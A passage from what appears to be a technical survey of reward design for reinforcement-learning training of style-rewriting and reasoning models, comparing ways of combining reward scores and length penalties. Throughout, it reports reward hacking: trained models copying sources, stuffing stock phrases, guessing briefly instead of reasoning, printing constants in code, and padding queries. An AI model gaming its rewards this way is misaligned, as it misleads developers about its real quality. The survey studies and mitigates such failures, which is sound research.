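The product differs from the mean mainly when a score is very low. The copy's mean is 83% of the sound rewrite's, but its product is only 9% of the sound rewrite's. The two rules nearly agree when scores are middling. In this example, they rank the stuffed text and the sound rewrite differently only when the stuffed text's fluency is between 0.55 and 0.60. Small changes to the formula can also change the ranking. If the style score is squared before multiplying, the stuffed text again scores higher than the sound rewrite,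 at 0.49 against 0.41.

The rewrite with the wrong date scores higher than the correct rewrite on style, semantic similarity and fluency. If raising a score never lowers the combined reward, the rewrite with the wrong date will therefore get at least as high a reward as the correct one, whatever the weights, exponents or thresholds.

### Adding style scores with changing weights

In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) compared five reward formulas for generating text in two styles at once, such as negative and informal. They trained Llama 2 7B with PPO to continue the first few words of tweets, film reviews and Wikipedia articles. The task had no source text to rewrite, so they used no similarity score, and only the KL penalty protected fluency.

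Four of the formulas add the classifiers' outputs with equal weights. They use the raw outputs (logits), the probabilities, the probabilities after calibration, which brings a classifier's confidence closer to its accuracy, or a simple mark of +1 for a probability of at least 0.5 and −1 otherwise. The fifth formula, dynamic weighting, gives more weight to whichever style the text lacks. The weight is the size of the gradient of the classifier's loss, divided by the total for all the classifiers. If $p_i$ is the probability of target style $i$ and each classifier has two classes, this works out as

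$$w_i=\frac{1-p_i}{\sum_j(1-p_j)}$$

A text with probabilities of 0.2 for negative and 0.9 for informal would have weights of 0.89 and 0.11.

The paper gives two versions of the resulting reward. In the first, the weights multiply the classifier outputs. In the second, each style contributes $w_i(1-p_i)$ if $p_i$ is above 0.5 and $-w_i(1-p_i)$ if it is not. A style's contribution then turns positive once the classifier accepts the text and shrinks towards zero as $p_i$ approaches 1, so exaggerating the style would gain nothing.

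These were the results for negative and informal text:

| Reward | Negative | Informal | Both | Perplexity | Repeated word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 45.6% | 59.3% | 38.5% | 76.6 | 28.0% |
| Calibrated probabilities | 45.9% | 66.1% | 19.0% | 73.5 | 29.7% |
| Logits | 56.3% | 74.5% | 52.7% | 98.9 | 16.5% |
| +1 or −1 | 62.0% | 76.0% | 56.8% | 32.3 | 28.0% |
| Dynamic weights | 65.9% | 76.7% | 60.3% | 31.5 | 16.7% |

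Calibration slightly raised the share of texts in each style but halved the share that combined both, so looking at each style separately would have been misleading. Perplexity was also a poor guide, because it was almost the same for the ±1 marks and the dynamic weights even though the ±1 model's text was much more repetitive.

Dynamic weights did best here, but their lead over the ±1 marks was small. For negative and formal text, the ±1 marks were about 10 percentage points ahead on formality, while dynamic weights were about 8 points ahead on negativity. The same classifiers that supplied the rewards also produced the style figures. Annotators compared dynamic weights only with logits, on 100 prompts, and more often preferred dynamic weights for both style and naturalness.

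de Langis and colleagues had already discarded runs that moved far from the original model, because those runs tended to produce repetitive text. The table therefore compares formulas after removing some of the worst failures. Even in the remaining models, controlling style changed the facts in continuations of Wikipedia articles. No reward covered factual accuracy, so no weighting of the style scores could have protected it.

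### A product with adjustable exponents

Liu and May tested a product on style rewriting itself. Their reward is

$$R=S^{\alpha}M^{\beta}F^{\gamma}$$

where $S$, $M$ and $F$ are the style, similarity and fluency scores. Taking logarithms turns the exponents into weights in a sum:

$$\log R=\alpha\log S+\beta\log M+\gamma\log F$$

The exponents address a problem with preference pairs. Liu and May train on the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring rewrites of each source, but the winner may score lower than the loser on style, similarity or fluency. They call such a score "reversed". For example, if the sound rewrite in the first table wins against the copy, similarity and fluency are both reversed, because the copy scores 1.00 on similarity and 0.95 on fluency, while the rewrite scores 0.80 on both. When the same score is reversed in many pairs, training lowers it.

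They choose the exponents anew in each round of training, by counting reversals:

1. With the other exponents at 1, they raise the style exponent until style has fewer reversals than similarity or fluency.
2. They raise the similarity exponent as far as they can while similarity still has more reversals than style.
3. They raise the fluency exponent as far as they can while fluency still has the most reversals.

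A cap keeps any exponent from growing too large. The procedure narrows the gaps between the scores, but it gives style the highest priority and fluency the lowest.

On a dataset of eleven styles, including Shakespeare and tweets, training on the plain product gave a slightly higher overall score than training on the product with exponents, but similarity fell severely. The overall score was also the plain product of the three scores, so the model trained on that product had an advantage. With exponents, the final scores were close together, at 0.75 for style, 0.80 for similarity and 0.80 for fluency.

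Human raters partly confirmed this balance. They judged 55 rewrites from each of three systems, and the table shows their ratings on a scale from 0 to 1.

| System | Meaning | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and May's model | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| STEER, an earlier system that used a plain product | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| GPT-3.5 with five examples in the prompt | 0.75 | 0.90 |

Liu and May's model preserved meaning better than STEER but wrote less fluently than either alternative. Some of its rewrites contained repetitions or invented content, which Liu and May take as a sign that the reward doesn't measure everything they wanted. On formality data the exponents helped little, because the model could already produce balanced rewrites easily.

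The choice of preference pairs also had a large effect. When Liu and May sampled only two rewrites per source, similarity fell from 0.80 to 0.69 while style stayed the same. When they picked the losing rewrite at random, similarity rose to 0.84 and style fell from 0.75 to 0.64. A developer who adjusts only the exponents may therefore miss this cause of imbalance.

Two newer papers focus more on the style score itself. *Unsupervised Text Style Transfer for Controllable Intensity* distinguishes levels of intensity, such as "positive" and "very positive", and checks both the whole sentence and its word choice. Rewarding a particular intensity should discourage exaggeration if the classifier can tell the levels apart. *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning* keeps a fixed weighted sum. Its style scorer was adapted from a semantic search model, and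 the paper warns that the score may still partly reflect shared words or meaning. The weight of 0.6 on "style" may therefore reward some content too.

### Giving one quality three times the weight

A larger weight does not reliably improve the quality it favours. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained two language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automatic checks scored each diagram for syntax (whether it followed the notation's rules), simplicity and agreement with a reference diagram. The training algorithm, GSPO, computes advantages within a group, as GRPO does. Rombach and colleagues compared equal weights with 3:1:1 weights favouring each quality in turn. The table shows scores averaged over the valid diagrams.

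| Model | Emphasis | Syntax | Simplicity | Agreement | Valid, out of 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
| | Syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| | Simplicity | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| | Agreement | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | None | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| | Syntax | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| | Simplicity | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
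| | Agreement | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

With Llama, each quality scored lower when it was given extra weight than under equal weights. With Qwen, extra weight improved simplicity but not the other two qualities. Rombach and colleagues suggest that a dominant score can leave too little variation within a group of outputs to guide training. They recommend equal weights as the default.

Their own data give reason for caution about that advice. They ran the equal-weight formula twice, with separately written code, and Llama's syntax score was 0.926 in one run and 0.869 in the other. Without an initial stage of imitation training, the scores were 0.664 and 0.839, and emphasising agreement beat the weaker equal-weight run on all three qualities. With one run per version and only one ratio tested, some of the apparent effect of the weights may be chance.

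Qwen's simplicity score rose no matter which quality had the extra weight. A small, plain diagram is always easy to produce, but producing one that agrees with a reference requires understanding the description.

### Why an equal sum can favour the easier reward

In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, published in October 2026, Li, Woo and colleagues describe this kind of drift mathematically. They distinguish a primary reward, such as one for a correct answer, from an auxiliary reward, such as one for a short answer, and each is either 0 or 1. A rule for combining them is symmetric if swapping their values never changes the result, as with an equally weighted sum.

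Their model has three possible behaviours:

| Behaviour | Earns both | Primary only | Auxiliary only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing useful | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Pursue the auxiliary reward | $\eta$ | 0 | $1-\eta$ | 0 |
| Pursue the primary reward | $\eta$ | $(1-\eta)\rho$ | 0 | $(1-\eta)(1-\rho)$ |

Here $\eta$ measures how compatible the two rewards are, and $\rho$ is the chance of earning the primary reward in the cases where the output does not earn both. Let $f_0$ be the combined reward for earning neither and $f_1$ the combined reward for earning exactly one. Both pursuits earn both rewards equally often. In the remaining cases, pursuing the auxiliary reward always yields $f_1$, but pursuing the primary one yields $f_1$ only with probability $\rho$. The auxiliary pursuit is therefore ahead by

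$$(1-\eta)(1-\rho)(f_1-f_0)$$

which is positive whenever $\eta$ and $\rho$ are both below 1.

Li and colleagues prove that GRPO's average update then leads to a policy that always pursues the auxiliary reward, whatever mix of behaviours it starts with. Raising one output's reward while the rest of the group stays the same never lowers that output's advantage, so pursuing the auxiliary reward also has the higher expected advantage. The useless behaviour gradually disappears. Pursuing the primary reward may become more likely for a while, but eventually that behaviour disappears too.

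Suppose $\rho=0.9$, $\eta=0.1$ and the combined reward is the average of the two rewards. The auxiliary pursuit then gets a combined reward of 0.55, and the primary pursuit gets 0.505. If users give 90% of the weight to the primary quality, the true value is 0.19 for the auxiliary pursuit and 0.83 for the primary one. In a simulation that began with 45% of the probability on the primary pursuit and 5% on the auxiliary one, true quality first rose and then fell. After about 10,000 updates, the policy chose the auxiliary pursuit 99% of the time. This is over-optimisation even though both rewards measure exactly what they are supposed to.

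If users value the two qualities at $w_P$ and $w_A$, favouring the auxiliary reward does harm only when $\rho w_P>w_A$. The drift can also be too slow to matter. In one simulation with $\rho=0.5$ and $\eta=0.8$, it took a million updates.

Li and colleagues' model fits rewriting imperfectly. Copying resembles the model's auxiliary pursuit because it earns the similarity reward every time. But in the model both pursuits have the same chance of earning both rewards, whereas a competent rewrite often satisfies both the style and the similarity scorer and a copy almost never does. The theorem therefore does not imply that an equally weighted sum of the rewards always leads to copying.

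### Tests in mathematics and code

Li and colleagues tested the theory by training language models on mathematics problems with checkable answers. In one experiment, answers shorter than 200 tokens earned the auxiliary reward. In another, negative final answers earned it, although only about 5% of the problems had a negative answer. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B. Pass@4 is the chance that at least one of four attempts is correct.

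| Training reward | Brevity: pass@4 | Brevity: average length | Negative answers: pass@4 | Share of answers that were negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.076 | 497 | 0.076 | 0.5% |
| Correctness only | 0.634 | 310 | 0.634 | 3.9% |
| Equal sum | 0.220 | 9 | 0.041 | 100.0% |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.213 | 9 | 0.616 | 4.1% |
| Minimum | 0.219 | 9 | 0.051 | 76.1% |
| Gating | 0.581 | 175 | 0.632 | 4.1% |

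When the rewards, including one for brevity, were added with equal weights, the model stopped reasoning and gave only a guess of about nine tokens. With MO-GRPO, which rescales each reward separately, the model did the same and reached a pass@4 of only 0.217.

The theorem's symmetric rules do not include the minimum, which is zero when only one reward is earned, but the minimum still failed. Because the rewards were 0 or 1, the minimum equals the product, so a plain product would have failed too.

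Li and colleagues' published rates let us work out why. The next table shows the average reward that each rule would give to the short guesses that the equal sum produced and to the solutions of the model trained only on correctness.

| Rule | Short guesses | Worked solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two rewards | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.29 | 0.47 |
| Minimum or product | 0.21 | 0.12 |
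| Gating | 0.21 | 0.31 |

About 21% of the guesses were correct, and all of them were short. Only 12% of the worked solutions were both correct and short. The minimum therefore rewarded guessing more than working out the answer, because it gave no credit for a correct solution that ran over the limit.

On programming tasks, the primary reward was passing all the tests and the auxiliary reward was speed. When the two were added with equal weight, Qwen3-4B's pass@4 was 0.350, compared with 0.593 when only correctness was rewarded. Some programs printed a constant without reading their input. Gating kept pass@4 at 0.595 and reduced the average running time from 486 to 434 milliseconds.

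With other models, the equal sum did not always fail quickly or completely. The accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a larger model, held for most of a run that rewarded negative answers, then fell to 4.4%, compared with 70.8% when trained on correctness alone. With a reward for brevity, its accuracy ended at 57.9%. On two Llama models trained for brevity, the minimum kept accuracy between 55% and 62%, not far below gating's 66% and 63%. Training on correctness alone reached 77% on both.

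### Why a small weight may not be enough

Weights of 0.9 for correctness and 0.1 for brevity did not work, even though worked solutions earned much more on average than guesses. They failed because the brevity weight cancels in any group without a correct answer, as the weight of the prediction reward did in Wang's experiments. There must have been many such groups early in training, since the untrained Qwen3-4B solved only about 5% of the problems per attempt.

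Li and colleagues calculated how small the auxiliary weight must be in their model when no output can earn both rewards. The table gives the largest safe ratio of auxiliary to primary weight.

| Primary success rate $\rho$ | GRPO, starting mostly with the primary pursuit | GRPO, starting mostly with the auxiliary pursuit | Without dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.9 |
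| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.7 |
| 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.29 | 0.5 |
| 0.3 | 0.21 | None found | 0.3 |

A weight that is safe for easy problems can fail on hard ones, and a training set usually contains both. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with the auxiliary reward for negative answers at weights from 0.1 to 0.5. Smaller weights delayed the collapse, but in every run the model ended up giving almost all negative answers, with an accuracy of 2% or 3%, compared with 31% when it was rewarded for correctness alone.

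Qwen3-4B was the exception. In the same experiment, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 kept its scores in balance, and it reached a pass@4 of 0.616. It may have learned to solve problems quickly enough that most groups had a correct answer before negative answers spread. The same weights failed on this model when the auxiliary reward was for brevity, so a developer could not have predicted the outcome from model size alone.

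Removing the division by the standard deviation might make small weights safer, as the last column suggests. Li and colleagues tested that change only with equal weights, and it did not prevent the collapse.

### Gating

Li and colleagues' remedy, Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), pays the auxiliary reward only if the output has earned the primary one:

$$r=R_P\,\frac{1+\lambda R_A}{1+\lambda}$$

With $\lambda=1$, a wrong answer of any length earns 0, a long correct answer earns 0.5 and a short correct answer earns 1. Unlike the minimum and the product, this reward gives partial credit for a long correct answer. Li and colleagues prove that, in their model, GRPO with this reward always ends with the primary pursuit if $\rho$ is above zero. Changing $\lambda$ from 0.25 to 4 had little effect on accuracy in a test with Qwen3-1.7B.

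Gating has drawbacks. On Qwen3-4B, the brevity reward lowered pass@4 from 0.634 to 0.581, though answers were 44% shorter. The gate also does not discourage guessing on problems the model cannot solve, because a wrong answer gets no reward at any length. About 70% of the short answers from the gated Qwen3-1.7B were wrong.

To choose which reward should be the condition, Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone. They pick the one that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. The idea is that a shortcut, such as answering every question with the same negative number, is very rare in the original model's output, so learning it requires a large change. Correctness moved the policy least in every experiment. On Qwen3-4B, for example, the divergence was 1.01 after training on correctness and 4.18 after training on brevity.

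The same test could mislead a developer of a rewriting model. Training on similarity alone would teach the model to copy. If the model already copies many sentences, learning to copy more would change it only slightly, and the test might therefore lead the developer to choose similarity. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change does not guarantee that a reward matches what people want.

### What could serve as the condition in rewriting?

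In all of Li and colleagues' experiments, a program could check the primary reward against a known answer or a set of tests. Style rewriting has no such check, and it has at least two main goals, changing the style and keeping the meaning, whereas TAG assumes one.

Making style the condition would rule out copies, but stock phrases would pass. Similarity is a more natural choice. A copy would meet that condition but earn almost nothing for style, as in the first table. *Evaluating and Rewarding LALMs for Expressive Role-Play TTS via Mean Continuation Log-Probability* (2026) uses this arrangement for expressive speech. The reward is zero if errors in the spoken words exceed a limit, however expressive the voice is, to prevent what the paper calls "expressive gibberish". But this check compares the spoken words with a script, which would not suit a rewrite that is supposed to use different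 words.

A gate would also have changed the incentives in the Guinness example, where Zogaj and colleagues added the rewards together. An output that failed the similarity condition could not then have made up for it by being harder to translate.

How the reward treats outputs above the threshold matters too. *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026) gives zero up to a minimum similarity $\tau$ and then rewards further closeness in proportion:

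$$R=\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\quad\text{for } s>\tau$$

That suits its task, in which $s$ compares the output with a correct reference text. If $s$ instead compared a rewrite with its source and $\tau$ were 0.7, a rewrite scoring 0.80 would receive a reward of 0.33, while an exact copy of the source would receive 1.00. The fixed reward that Zogaj and colleagues adopted avoids giving copies this advantage.

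Embedding similarity is a weak test of meaning in either form. Frias's results show that it accepts reversed instructions, and training can make it less reliable. *GRAPE* (2025) describes a model that learned to rewrite search queries. When the model was rewarded for similarity, average similarity kept rising, but the share of searches that ranked the right result first steadily fell.

A stricter condition could combine several checks. For models that give short answers to questions about images, *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* (2026) averages three scores:

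- the cosine similarity between the answer and the correct one
- a language model's judgment of whether each follows from the other or contradicts it
- the overlap in names and other entities

The answer earns +1 if the weighted average passes a threshold and −1 otherwise. With averaging, a high cosine similarity can make up for a wrong name. A developer of a rewriting model could instead require the output to pass each check separately.

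The check on names, numbers and dates comes closest to a verifiable reward. Adding it to the gate in the first table would give the polished rewrite with the wrong date a reward of zero and leave the sound rewrite in first place. The check would have to match "3" with "three o'clock" when they mean the same time, or it would reject good rewrites. None of these works tested such a gate on style rewriting.

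Another way to choose the condition is to check which score agrees best with human preferences. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026), a study of image generation, divides scorers into strong and weak by how accurately they predict those preferences, and hypothesises that models exploit the weak ones more easily. Such agreement is a reasonable first filter, but Wahi's proxy A agreed well with the true reward before training and still failed under strong optimisation.

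A condition can be so strict that every rewrite in a group fails it. All the rewards are then equal, so the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. *Reinforced Curriculum Pre-Alignment for Domain-Adaptive VLMs* deals with this by starting with a low threshold and raising it during training.

The reward for invalid output can also matter. Rombach and colleagues gave invalid diagrams a reward of −1 in most runs and 0 in others. The choice made no significant difference for Llama. Without the penalty, Qwen produced nearly the same simple structure for every description, scoring about 0.75 for syntax each time. They suggest that the penalty had kept Qwen's diagrams varied, since different processes need different valid structures, though this too rests on single runs.

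Once most rewrites meet the condition, a gate no longer limits the remaining reward. If every output in a group passes on similarity and fluency, style alone determines the advantages. A rewrite with one more stock phrase could then score higher than a plainer one, as long as it still passed. A cap on the style reward would limit this effect. For example, every rewrite the classifier scores above 0.8 could receive the same reward, much as CALIF gives a fixed bonus within a range of likelihoods.

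## What do length penalties prevent, and what failures do they cause?

Stock phrases and repeated points usually make a rewrite longer, so developers often add a length penalty, a term that lowers the reward as the output grows or moves away from a target length. A program can count words exactly, so length is much easier to control than style or meaning. But too strong a penalty teaches the model to leave things out, and some rewards favour short text even without one.

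### How length affects the rewards

Reward models trained on human preferences tend to favour long answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* suggests that people find complex answers hard to judge and take length as a sign of thoroughness, and that the reward model learns the same bias. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Goyal and colleagues found that answers kept growing during training and that much of the measured improvement came from length. In 2024, Chen and colleagues proposed ODIN, a reward model with separate outputs for length and quality, and used only the quality output as the reward.

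Later work found the problem elsewhere. According to the survey, models that score individual steps of reasoning give longer steps higher scores even when the logic is the same. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) reports that without a length penalty, a model's final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about as long. In rewriting, a style classifier could have a similar bias if the formal sentences in its training data are longer than the informal ones.

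Likelihood can favour short text when summed over tokens and long text when averaged. A token's log-probability is never above zero, so an extra token cannot raise the sum. At an average of −1.5 per token, a 7-token sentence totals −10.5 and a 15-token sentence −22.5. Gong and colleagues divided by length, which removes this preference for short text, but the average can then favour long repetition, as in Yoon and colleagues' experiment with a likelihood bonus.

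GRPO adds a length bias whatever the rewards are. The original objective averages over the tokens of each output before averaging over outputs, so each token in an output of length $L_i$ gets a weight proportional to $A_i/L_i$. If two bad rewrites both have an advantage of −1, each token gets −0.05 in a 20-token rewrite but only −0.01 in a 100-token one. Training therefore discourages long bad outputs less per token, and reinforces short good outputs more. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group, which gives every token the same base weight, so a long output has more total influence on the update.

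### The main forms of length penalty

In the table, $r$ is the reward before the penalty, $L$ is the output's length and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength.

| Form | Reward with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Hard cap | $r$ if $L\le L_{\max}$, otherwise 0 |
| Charge per token | $r-\lambda L$ |
| Threshold with a gradual slope | $r-\lambda\min\big(1,\max(0,\frac{L-T}{W})\big)$ |
| Ratio to a target length | $r\cdot\min\big(1,\frac{L^*}{L}\big)^{\lambda}$ |
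| Successful outputs only | $1-\alpha\,\text{sigmoid}\big(\frac{L-\mu}{s}\big)$ if correct, otherwise 0 |

A hard cap is the simplest length penalty. *DLER* (2025), a training recipe from NVIDIA for models that reason at length, combines a cap with changes to the training algorithm. It shortened outputs by over 70% and was more accurate than earlier methods. The paper attributes the accuracy losses seen with length penalties to poor optimisation rather than to overly simple penalties. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) assigns a reward of −1 to outputs over the cap, which is lower than its reward for a wrong answer, because about 10% of the model's outputs had become abnormally long through repetition.

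A per-token penalty applies even to short outputs. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) divides the output's length by the maximum length and subtracts half the result from the reward. This improved accuracy and efficiency on a yes-or-no task about stories, but according to the paper, such a penalty would probably be harder to balance in long-form writing. A threshold penalty starts only after $T$ tokens and increases over the next $W$ tokens.

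The last row comes from Arora and Zanette (2025), as described in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026). $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same prompt. With $\alpha=1$, a correct answer of average length gets a reward of 0.50, one a standard deviation shorter gets 0.73, and one a standard deviation longer gets 0.27. A wrong answer gets 0, however short it is. Each prompt has its own average, so answers to hard problems aren't penalised for being longer than answers to easy ones. But the method needs a way to check whether an answer is correct, which style rewriting lacks.

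### How strong should the penalty be?

Suppose a model can produce a long, a medium or a one-token output, and the developer subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward for every token. The numbers are invented.

| Output | Quality | λ = 0.0005 | λ = 0.001 | λ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 tokens | 0.80 | **0.650** | 0.500 | −0.700 |
| 150 tokens | 0.70 | 0.625 | **0.550** | −0.050 |
| 1 token | 0.15 | 0.150 | 0.149 | **0.145** |

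The long output scores highest until $\lambda$ reaches $0.10/150\approx0.00067$, where the penalty on its extra tokens cancels its extra quality. Above $0.55/149\approx0.0037$, the single token scores highest because the length penalty on the better outputs outweighs their extra quality. When Li and colleagues used a separate reward for brevity in mathematics, their model similarly ended up producing guesses of about nine tokens.

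A penalty strength that suits one text can fail on another. If the long and medium outputs had 30 and 15 tokens, with the same qualities as before, $\lambda=0.005$ would favour the 30-token output. A developer who uses one penalty strength for both short messages and long letters may therefore get padded messages and letters that leave out needed content.

GRPO can also make a weak length penalty act like a strong one. If all the outputs in a group have the same quality, the penalty's weight $\lambda$ cancels out, as the weight of Wang's prediction reward did.

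Multiplying the reward by a length penalty avoids the collapse to one token in this example. With a target of 150 tokens, the ratio penalty lowers only the long output's reward. The medium output stays at 0.70 and the single token at 0.15 for any $\lambda$. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compared subtractive and multiplicative penalties in training. Subtracting a length term lowered the task reward at every strength tested, while the reward kept rising under the multiplicative penalty.

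The penalty's effect also depends on what the model can already do. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applied the same length penalty to one model at two stages of pretraining. After 50,000 steps, the penalty produced a model that was accurate and brief. After 5,000 steps, training failed because the model had not yet learned to give correct answers of medium length.

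### When a length bonus reverses the quality signal

A length term can change the advantage of an output even when it leaves that output's own reward unchanged. Suppose four rewrites have quality scores of 0.80, 0.78, 0.76 and 0.74, with a mean of 0.77. The developer gives the last one a bonus of 0.06 for being short. This raises the mean reward to 0.785, so the second rewrite falls from just above average to just below it. Training now discourages that rewrite, although its quality score has not changed. Training also favours the worst rewrite as strongly as the best, because both now have a reward of 0.80.

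Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, measured how often a length penalty changes the sign of an advantage. They applied GR³, the multiplicative method from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, to stored groups of outputs. With continuous quality scores, 11.73% of the advantages changed sign. When they converted the same scores to 0s and 1s, only 0.30% did. Style, similarity and fluency scores are usually continuous, so rewriting is probably closer to the first case.

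Their alternative, QGLAS, adds length after calculating the advantages:

1. It calculates each output's advantage from quality alone.
2. It averages the lengths of the outputs with positive advantages.
3. It gives a bonus to each of those outputs that is shorter than this average. The bonus grows with the difference, up to a limit.
4. It makes the bonus smaller when the good outputs already differ clearly in quality.

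Only positive advantages change, and they only increase, so no advantage can change sign. Weng and colleagues trained two models on general instructions, writing and advice. They chose penalty strengths that made outputs about 30% shorter than those from training on quality alone. Scores are averages over three benchmarks, and lengths include the model's reasoning.

| Training | Qwen3-4B score | Tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash score | Tokens |
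|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.46 | 3,792 | 42.95 | 6,571 |
| Quality only | 32.04 | 4,207 | 60.30 | 7,199 |
| GR³ | 29.20 | 2,824 | 55.14 | 4,780 |
| GRLC, another reward-level method | 29.14 | 2,877 | 54.80 | 4,935 |
| QGLAS | 32.28 | 2,845 | 60.03 | 4,904 |

QGLAS kept nearly all the average gain from training, while the other two methods lost between a quarter and a third of it. With both models, QGLAS scored slightly higher than training on quality alone on creative writing, the benchmark closest to rewriting.

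Training on quality alone lowered GLM's score for following precise instructions from 53.00 to 40.11, and QGLAS lowered it slightly further, to 39.00. The average does not show this loss. Keeping the sign of a quality score helps only if the score is right. If the score favours a bad rewrite, QGLAS will favour that rewrite even more strongly when it is short.

### A target based on the source

A rewriting model has a natural reference length, because the source shows roughly how much there is to say. The good formal version of the XFORMAL sentence has seven words and its source has nine. The message about Tuesday has 11 words, and the formal version that keeps the facts has 15. These ratios, 0.78 and 1.36, suggest a range instead of an exact target:

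$$r'=r\cdot\min\left(1,\ \frac{L}{0.7\,L_{\text{src}}},\ \frac{1.5\,L_{\text{src}}}{L}\right)$$

where $L_{\text{src}}$ is the source's length. For the Tuesday message, anything from 8 to 16 words keeps its full reward. "My child is ill", with four words, keeps 52% of it. The source followed by a complete formal version has 26 words and keeps 63%. The range therefore discourages both omissions and the trick of keeping the source and adding a rewrite after it.

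The limits of 0.7 and 1.5 are illustrative. A developer could set them from human rewrites in the target style, since a simplified text may need more words than a formal one. Very short sources also need a higher upper limit. "Thx!" could reasonably become "Thank you very much", which has four times as many words.

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three penalties based on a reference length, taken from a correct answer instead of a source. The model listed the emotions shown in a video. The scoring ignored synonyms, so extra words could only help the model match the correct list, and it learned to write long lists of near-synonyms. Each penalty multiplied the reward by a factor when the model's list had more words ($L$) than the correct one ($L^*$). The middle column shows the share of the reward a six-word list would keep if the correct list had three words.

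| Penalty | Share of reward kept | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 68.39 |
| $\log L^*/\log L$ | 61% | 68.05 |
| $L^*/L$ | 50% | 67.79 |
| $1/(L-L^*+1)$ | 25% | 67.60 |

All three penalties stopped the overlong lists and lowered the benchmark score by less than one point. Like the reward, the benchmark doesn't penalise padding, so part of that drop may be the loss of points that padding had gained. Lian and colleagues advise against the penalty in the last row because the training reward got worse with it. If the correct list has one word, the logarithmic form gives any longer list no reward, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

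### A search-query rewriter that padded its queries

*CoRe* (Wen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at TikTok that rewrites search queries for a short-video service. When someone searches right after watching a video, a 7-billion-parameter model uses that video to make the query more specific. The service's own relevance model supplied the reward. A rewrite scored well if it was more relevant to videos people clicked on than to videos they ignored or to random ones. Rewrites could be at most 30 tokens long.

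During a pilot, the average rewrite slowly grew longer from week to week and more and more rewrites hit the length cap, while the reward and related measures kept improving. Wen and colleagues found that the model had learned to add phrases covering several things the person might have meant. These phrases raised the reward because the relevance model scored queries slightly higher when they shared more words with a video, and because the clicked videos covered a wider range of intentions than the ignored ones.

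The relevance model scored only the first 30 tokens of each rewrite, because the search system would use no more than that. A rewrite that would have run much longer therefore got the same score as one that ended at 30 tokens. The 30-token cap limited the length of the text used in searches, but it did not reward the model for finishing within that limit.

The repaired reward was

$$r=r_{\text{base}}\cdot\min\left(\frac{25}{L},1\right)^{0.05}\cdot0.98^{\,c}$$

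where $c$ is 1 if the rewrite hit the cap and 0 otherwise. The penalty is small. A 30-token rewrite that hits the cap still keeps about 97% of its reward. Wen and colleagues trained the model twice on the same week of data, with and without the penalty, and tested both versions on the following week.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1.334 | 1.352 |
| Relevance to clicked videos | 0.374 | 0.394 |
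| Average length in tokens | 27.56 | 22.89 |
| Share of rewrites hitting the cap | 82% | 38% |

The penalty is part of the reward, so it could account for most of the reward's small rise. Relevance to clicked videos is measured without the penalty and rose by 5%, so the padding had not been helping. Such a small penalty may have been enough because the system samples 30 rewrites per query and trains on the two best and the two worst. A difference of a few percent can therefore change which rewrites it selects.

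This is one of the few cases from a working rewriting product, but it is a single comparison, and the output is a query that no one reads. In a formal letter, padding would also waste the reader's time. A similarity model could miss the padding there in the same way if it cuts off long inputs before scoring them.

### Outputs that became too short

Training can also shorten outputs when nobody has asked for brevity. Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions about images, many of them in mathematics. Its reward for accuracy rose during training, but its answers kept getting shorter and were often incomplete. They added a penalty for wrong answers that were shorter than the shortest correct answer in the same group:

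$$-\min\big(\max(L_{\text{min}}-L,\,0),\,P_{\max}\big)$$

where $L_{\text{min}}$ is the length of that correct answer and $P_{\max}$ limits the penalty. Correct answers could be as short as the model liked.

The penalty stabilised the length, but its effect on accuracy was mixed.

| Benchmark | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| MathVerse | 41.88 | 44.52 |
| MathVista | 67.40 | 68.00 |
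| MATH-Vision | 25.92 | 24.08 |
| MMMU | 48.00 | 47.11 |
| MMMU-Pro | 32.08 | 31.56 |

Two scores went up and three went down, and the average stayed at about 43.1. Gulhane and Indurthi highlight the gains on MathVerse and MathVista, but these results don't show that the penalty improved the model overall. The formula also needs at least one correct answer in the group, so it gives no guidance when every answer is wrong.

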